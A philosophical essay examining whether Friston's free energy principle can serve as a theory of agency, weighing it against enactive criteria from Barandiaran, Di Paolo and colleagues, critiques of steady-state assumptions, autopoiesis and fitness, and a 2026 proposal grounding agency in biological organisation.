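Even a rock can have a Markov blanket, so we need a standard of agency that doesn't come from the free energy principle to judge whether the principle describes agents.

On the standard philosophical conception, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, agents are beings that can act intentionally, and an action is intentional because the agent's mental states and events cause it. A woman who goes to the kitchen because she wants water meets this standard, but a bacterium presumably doesn't. According to the same entry, some beings seem to have genuine agency without being capable of intentional action. Because Friston's principle is supposed to cover cells as well as people, a less demanding standard is a fairer test of it.

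### Three conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), propose a standard that simple organisms can meet. They complain that most definitions rely on words that need explaining as much as "agent" does. A well-known AI textbook, for example, counts anything as an agent if we can view it as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors. Barandiaran and his colleagues start from the everyday idea that an agent does something by itself, in some environment, according to goals or norms, and derive three conditions from it.

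*Individuality* requires that a system mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them. Gravity holds a planetary system together, but astronomers still decide what belongs to it. A living cell in a pond, by contrast, builds the membrane that separates it from the water. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that individuality can't always depend on an observer, because the observer would then need another observer to count as an individual, and so on without end.

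*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the source of its own activity. One could try to define this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird is acting even though the wind does most of the work. One could also look for statistical signs that changes in the system come before changes in its surroundings. But a diver and someone who has fallen off a cliff look much the same for most of the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define asymmetry by who changes the terms of the interaction. With slightly simplified symbols, they write

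dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δk = H(S), where k is part of Q.

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations treat the system and the environment alike. The third applies only at certain times and describes how the system's state changes some of these conditions, k. The diver's legs change one condition, contact with the ground, and gravity produces the rest of the dive.

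The remaining condition, *normativity*, is that the system regulates its activity by norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. A planet doesn't meet this condition, because it can't fail to follow its orbit. A patient with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremor, but the tremor isn't an action because she doesn't regulate it by any norm of her own. In the simplest organisms, norms come from metabolism. The chemical reactions that make up a cell stop unless the cell gets what it needs, so some surroundings are good for it and others are bad. People also follow norms learned from others. Barandiaran and colleagues accept these as a person's own if she has taken them on and is affected by success or failure.

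They apply the conditions to five cases. The table adds a rock, a thermostat and a person reaching for a glass of water.

| Case | Marks itself off? | Source of the activity? | Norms of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Rock cooling at night | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat turning on a heater | No | Arguably | No | No |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
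| Patient with a tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person reaching for a glass | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A thermostat fails the requirements for agency however well it works. It switches the heater, so it arguably changes the terms on which it and the room interact, but a manufacturer assembled it and a householder chose 20 °C. If the room stays at 15 °C, the householder is uncomfortable but the thermostat is unharmed, whereas a bacterium that fails to find food eventually dies.

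### From the rock to the person

The free energy principle applies to rocks, thermostats, bacteria and people. One commenter on Byrnes's post, who defends active inference, grants that even rocks "learn" about their environment under the principle, because a rock's temperature can count as an inference about the temperature outside. Friston and colleagues describe a thermostat as sentient in a weak sense.

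Admitting rocks is not the only difficulty. The conditions in the table apply to episodes, whereas a Markov blanket belongs to a thing. A bacterium may take in water passively at one moment and swim towards food the next, and only the swimming is an action. The bacterium has a Markov blanket throughout, so having one can't be what makes the swimming an action.

A defender could answer that the blanket includes active states, and that these do more when the bacterium swims. This helps with the bacterium but not with the tremor, because the tremor moves the hand through the same muscles as a deliberate reach. A better answer is that the patient expects her hand to be still, so the tremor raises her free energy while a reach lowers it. But after ten years she may expect the tremor, and her model then predicts it well even though the tremor still isn't something she does.

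### Things that must infer their own actions

Friston and his colleagues don't claim that everything with a blanket is an agent. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, the 2022 paper that rebuilt the theory on histories, sorts things, which it calls particles, into kinds. *Inert* particles have no active states, while *active* particles do. *Conservative* particles have internal and active states that are almost free of random disturbances. *Strange* particles, which matter most for agency, have active states that influence their internal states only indirectly, through their effects on the particle's senses.

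In the row of four weights joined by springs, the active weight pulls directly on the internal one, so the row is not a strange particle. A person is a better candidate, because when she lifts her arm in the dark, her brain learns where the arm is from receptors in the muscles and joints. If she had lost feeling in that arm and someone held it down, she might believe she had lifted it. Her own movement is therefore one of the hidden causes her brain has to work out, along with the position of the glass. Friston and colleagues conclude that strange particles look as if they infer their own actions, which gives them an apparent autonomy or agency.

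This improves on the bare blanket because it excludes rocks and picks out something that matters for planning. An agent that compares plans has to treat its own future actions as uncertain. But an electronic thermostat can also count as strange, because its controller may receive only a reading of the room's temperature and have no connection back from the heater. If an engineer added a wire that signalled to the controller whether the heater was on, the thermostat would become ordinary, even though direct knowledge of its own actions should not make a system less of an agent.

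The classification also doesn't account for norms. A warm room is neither good nor bad for the thermostat, with or without the extra wire. And whether something counts as "inert" depends on what is left out of the model, since even a rock warms the air around it after a sunny day.

### Changing the rules along the way

Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency belong to the *enactive approach*, which holds that minds arise from the activity by which organisms maintain themselves and engage with their surroundings. More than two dozen articles have linked this approach to the free energy principle, and some say that the principle absorbs it. *Laying down a forking path* (Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, 2022) argues that the two are incompatible in their current forms.

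Their main argument starts from the steady-state density, on which the usual derivation of the principle relies. An organism will sometimes die unless it changes the conditions of its interaction with the world, the k in the third equation above. They call the ability to make such changes *adaptivity*. Changing these conditions also changes the laws by which the organism's states evolve, so the old density no longer describes it. An organism therefore cannot regulate itself in this way and also remain in a steady state.

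The last step does not follow, because regulation is compatible with a steady state when the organism keeps returning to the same few modes. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, separated by tumbles of about a tenth of a second that point it in a new direction. Each switch changes how the cell interacts with the water. But we can treat the mode of swimming as one more variable. The cell runs about 91% of the time and tumbles about 9% of the time, and these proportions can stay the same all day. Barandiaran and colleagues anticipated this kind of redescription and replied that some conditions are too general to turn into variables.

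The argument is much stronger for changes that happen once. When an infant moves from crawling to walking, it uses its muscles in new sequences and can reach things that were out of range. Di Paolo and colleagues call such processes *historical*, because they change what a system can do as well as which state it is in. Their examples include metamorphosis, acquired immunity, habits and trauma.

Di Paolo and colleagues consider several replies Friston could make. Andy Clark has suggested treating an insect's whole life cycle, including metamorphosis, as a single strategy for minimising free energy. Smaller regimes, such as being a caterpillar, would then be parts of one lifelong steady state. Di Paolo and colleagues answer that this would make everything an organism does routine. Someone who learns to drive does so once, so there is no steady frequency with which she goes from being unable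 to drive to being able to. Another option is that she passes through a series of steady states that nobody could list in advance. That fits the facts better, but the principle would then not explain what starts each transition, how long it lasts or which norms guide it.

Some defenders treat the steady state as an idealisation that holds over a limited period. Di Paolo and colleagues reply that a universal principle cannot depend on an assumption that holds only sometimes. They compare such a principle to a theory that assumes the Earth's surface is flat, which is useful over short distances but cannot be used to work out the shape of the Earth or where the approximation fails.

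The later 2022 version of the theory, which is based on histories, answers part of this objection because it does not assume a steady state. But Friston and colleagues keep the equations of motion fixed over the period they consider, so if that period includes metamorphosis, one set of equations would have to describe both the caterpillar and the butterfly.

The principle would need one set of variables for which the boundary lasts and the equations stay fixed while a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. If the variables describe molecules, the equations stay fixed because the laws of chemistry don't change, but the molecules that form the boundary soon scatter, as a cell's do. If the variables describe legs and appetites, the insect keeps its boundary but the equations change, because a butterfly has wings and no longer eats leaves. Di Paolo and colleagues report that in 2019 Friston himself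 called the constant flux of matter through such systems an unresolved challenge.

Matteo Colombo and Cory Wright had already noticed the tension with history when they asked whether the free energy principle could be a first principle for the life sciences, one from which biologists could derive explanations of particular organisms. To use it, biologists first have to learn from physiology and development which variables describe the organism and how long its way of working will last. Friston's comparison with Hamilton's principle supports the free energy principle as mathematics, but biologists would still have to do most of the explaining before they could apply it.

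Di Paolo and colleagues do not offer a proof of impossibility, and they do not object to using models based on free energy where these help to interpret data. For example, an experimenter who studies a practised reaching movement for an hour can safely assume that the person's way of reaching stays the same.

### Making one's own parts

The enactive approach grew out of the theory of *autopoiesis*, or self-making, which the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that continually remakes itself and so sets itself apart as a distinct thing. Friston wrote in 2013 that his analysis of systems with a Markov blanket could account for autopoiesis, since such systems appear to maintain their own structure.

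Di Paolo and colleagues reply with the example of a crystal growing in a solution. It organises itself, has a definite shape and may last for millions of years, but no process in the crystal keeps remaking the processes that formed it. Persistence and order are therefore not enough for autopoiesis. They aren't necessary in the form Friston has in mind either, because a dog's body changes greatly between puppyhood and old age while the dog remains a self-making system. Its processes continue to depend on one another in the same way, and a distribution over bodily states doesn't record that dependence.

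Friston acknowledged in the same 2013 paper that telling an organism from a petrified stone takes more than low entropy. The philosopher Kathryn Nave centres her criticism on this gap, first in her doctoral thesis and then in her book *A Drive to Survive* (2025). A stone lasts as long as nothing disturbs it, but an organism's parts break down even when left alone, so it has to keep making new ones, using parts that are themselves breaking down. Nave argues that a theory about how a thing stays within its typical states presupposes that the thing continues to exist, which is what most needs explaining in an organism.

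Defenders could describe self-production in the theory's terms. The amount of each protein in a cell is one of the cell's states, and making more protein returns that state to its typical range. But a technician could keep the enzyme level in a vat within the same range by topping it up whenever it falls. The level could then have the same distribution in the vat as in the cell, and the principle could apply to both, even though only the cell makes its own enzymes. Friston and colleagues leave open how their kinds of particle relate to autopoiesis (self-production).

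An agent may not need to make its own parts. Barandiaran and colleagues say that their definition isn't restricted to living things, and that the self-sustaining organisation could be psychological or cultural. They are not persuaded that most robots are agents, since people call them that because the parts move together and the designer finds the result useful. A robot that formed intentions and acted on them, but whose owner replaced every worn part, would be an agent on the standard conception in philosophy. It would not be one on the enactive conception unless something else about it, such as a set of habits, sustained itself. Neither verdict follows from the robot's free energy, so the principle can't settle this dispute.

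### Having something at stake

A closely related objection, about meaning, is that having low free energy cannot be what makes anything matter to a system. Sugar matters to a bacterium in the modest sense that the bacterium is better off with it. But free energy measures only how well beliefs fit, and a belief can fit perfectly even when nothing is at stake.

Some of the people who raise this objection favour the principle. Di Paolo and colleagues quote Michael Kirchhoff, who defends it, as conceding in 2018 that nothing in it accounts for "the constitution of a meaningful perspective". Kirchhoff and Tom Froese had already worried that if minimising free energy were enough for a mind, minds would be almost everywhere, including in candle flames. They proposed using the enactive concepts of autonomy and adaptivity to narrow the principle. Julian Kiverstein tries to show that the principle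 does supply norms by identifying minimising free energy with the process by which an organism makes itself an individual, so that norms arising from that process also arise from minimising free energy. If the two were identical, the principle would supply norms for organisms, but also for the rock.

Active inference models contain something like norms, namely preferred outcomes. An animal might prefer sugar with probability 0.9 and poison with probability 0.1. If we swap the two numbers, a plan that leads to poison nine times out of ten has a risk of zero, the lowest possible value, so the plan is successful by the model's standard even though the animal dies. Something makes sugar good and poison bad for a real animal whatever the numbers are, but in the model this depends on the modeller assigning them correctly.

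Di Paolo and colleagues add that the world changes organisms directly, as well as by giving them information. Drinking water ends thirst by changing the body, and weightlessness makes a cosmonaut's bones less dense. They also point out that what counts as information depends on skills that people acquire by handling things. A potter can feel whether clay is ready to shape, while a beginner feels only that it is wet. An account that begins with an agent receiving information therefore leaves out how some things came to be informative for it.

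Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese have since proposed using the enactive approach to explain why things matter to an organism, and active inference to model it mathematically. That is a sensible way to use both, but it means giving up the claim that minimising free energy is what makes something an agent.

Most biologists would trace an organism's norms to natural selection. In a 2022 commentary, Walter Veit and Heather Browning argued that the most serious problem for the wider claims made for the principle is that no one has convincingly explained how minimising free energy relates to fitness. They find no good argument that lowering free energy raises fitness, even on average.

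Suppose some fish in a lake keep to the shallows and leave an average of one surviving offspring each. Others roam the open water, where many die young, but they leave an average of three. If the two types start out equally common, the roaming type makes up 75% of the next generation. Roaming fish live in a much wider range of conditions, so their states have higher entropy, but selection still favours them.

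If selection shapes inherited expectations, as Friston holds, the bold fish would come to expect open water. But we needed the numbers of offspring to predict which expectation would spread, and once we had them we didn't need free energy. To answer this objection, someone would have to predict from free energy alone which type of fish will take over.

This objection counts against the principle more as an explanation of where agents come from than as a definition of agents. A mule is nearly always sterile, but it is as clearly an agent as a horse is. Barandiaran and colleagues derive norms from self-maintenance rather than reproduction, so their account has no direct link to fitness either. They would have as much trouble as Friston explaining why a salmon swims upstream to spawn and die.

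### Moving the claim to active inference

In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Leventov concedes that active inference is a theory of agency but the free energy principle is not, which offers a way to avoid these objections. Active inference adds two assumptions, that agents have preferences about the future and that they choose actions by expected free energy. He considers these no more arbitrary than the assumptions needed to turn reinforcement learning into a general theory of agency. He doesn't expect the principle to explain where an agent's goals come from or what moves it to pursue them.

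The concession excludes the rock, which has no beliefs about the future in any useful sense. The thermostat is harder to exclude, and whether it is an agent depends on how one reads active inference. One can read it as a description, in which case a system counts as an agent if it behaves as if it were following preferences. A preference for 20 °C describes the thermostat's behaviour quite well. Da Costa and colleagues take this reading furthest, since their derivation covers any behaviour that meets certain physical assumptions, whatever the system's makers or owners intended.

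One can also read active inference as a hypothesis about mechanism, on which a system counts as an agent only if something inside it represents possible futures and compares them. This excludes the thermostat. It probably also excludes the bacterium, which finds food by comparing the present concentration of a chemical with that of a few seconds ago and tumbling less often when the concentration is rising. People would still qualify, as would some other animals and any computer program that runs the algorithm. The hypothesis is a reasonable theory of planning, but it doesn't supply the norms that the enactive conditions require, because the program would qualify as soon as a programmer typed in some preferences.

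### Grounding agency in organisation

Supporters of the enactive conditions have continued to develop them without free energy. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces agency from self-maintaining protocells, simple chemical precursors of living cells, to human autonomy. On this account, explaining an agent means talking about actions instead of events, norms instead of laws, and goals instead of equilibria. Separating goals from equilibria departs directly from Friston's approach, which treats goals as the states a system tends to return to.

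López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, try to keep Friston's mathematics while grounding agency in something else. They grant that free energy gives useful descriptions, but pendulums, power grids and candles may all have such descriptions. Citing Nave, they say the formalism cannot identify which systems produce their own boundaries and constraints. They therefore treat Markov blankets and active inference as "derived modeling tools".

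López-Díaz and Gershenson also argue that the 2009 conditions are too permissive because flames, hurricanes and thermostats all return to stable states. This seems unfair to Barandiaran and colleagues. They never count returning to a stable state as enough for agency, and their requirement that norms be the system's own already excludes the thermostat. The criticism applies better to the older cybernetic theories that López-Díaz and Gershenson put in the same group.

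López-Díaz and Gershenson start from *semantic closure*, an idea of the physicist Howard Pattee. In a living cell, symbols help to build the machinery that interprets them. Genes, for example, encode the enzymes that match each three-letter word of the genetic code to the right amino acid, and without those enzymes the cell could not read any gene, including the genes for the enzymes themselves. The loop takes time to close, because an enzyme must already exist to help make its own replacement, and must do so before it breaks down. They conclude that one can't understand this kind of organisation apart from time, because its parts act, decay and return at different rates.

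They represent it with a model of the cell as a system that fabricates and assembles its parts, and they add a time scale to each process. Deleting particular relations from the model gives weaker kinds of organisation, which they use to distinguish four properties that other theories often conflate.

| Property | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Regenerates the constraints that make it work, such as enzymes and membranes, while taking in matter from outside |
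| Goal-directedness | Maintains itself in ways that favour its own viability |
| Agency | Adjusts its interaction with the environment in anticipation of what may happen |
| Open-endedness | Rebuilds the variables, abilities and norms that define its future viability |

López-Díaz and Gershenson don't present these as successive evolutionary stages, and they expect exceptions. The last property covers the historical changes that Di Paolo and colleagues say a steady state leaves out. When López-Díaz and Gershenson use probabilities, they use a network of variables whose joint distribution depends on context and earlier interactions, so the distribution can change as the organism does.

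The 2026 proposal reverses the order of Friston's argument, which begins with a Markov blanket and derives inference and agency from the physics. Under the proposal, a biologist would first find out which constraints a system regenerates and how it anticipates events, partly by intervening on it, and only then decide where to draw a blanket and which preferences to write into a model. Those preferences would come from what the system needs to continue existing, which is independent of the model, so swapping the preference values assigned to sugar and poison would be a factual mistake.

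Much then depends on what counts as anticipation. *E. coli* usually meets lactose before maltose on its way through a mammal's gut, and lactose begins to switch on its genes for using maltose. This looks like anticipation, although the cell inherited the response through evolution and makes no forecast itself. A heating timer that warms the house before anyone wakes up also acts ahead of events. López-Díaz and Gershenson can exclude the timer because a householder set it, and they require anticipation to come from the system's own organisation.

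It is less clear whether they should include the bacterium, and their proposal is meant to make such questions testable. They list provisional signs to look for in experiments, including evidence that a system modulates its surroundings in advance and that it acquires skills that improve its viability. This is still a research programme, and its value will depend on whether biologists who apply those signs to the same cell reach the same conclusion.
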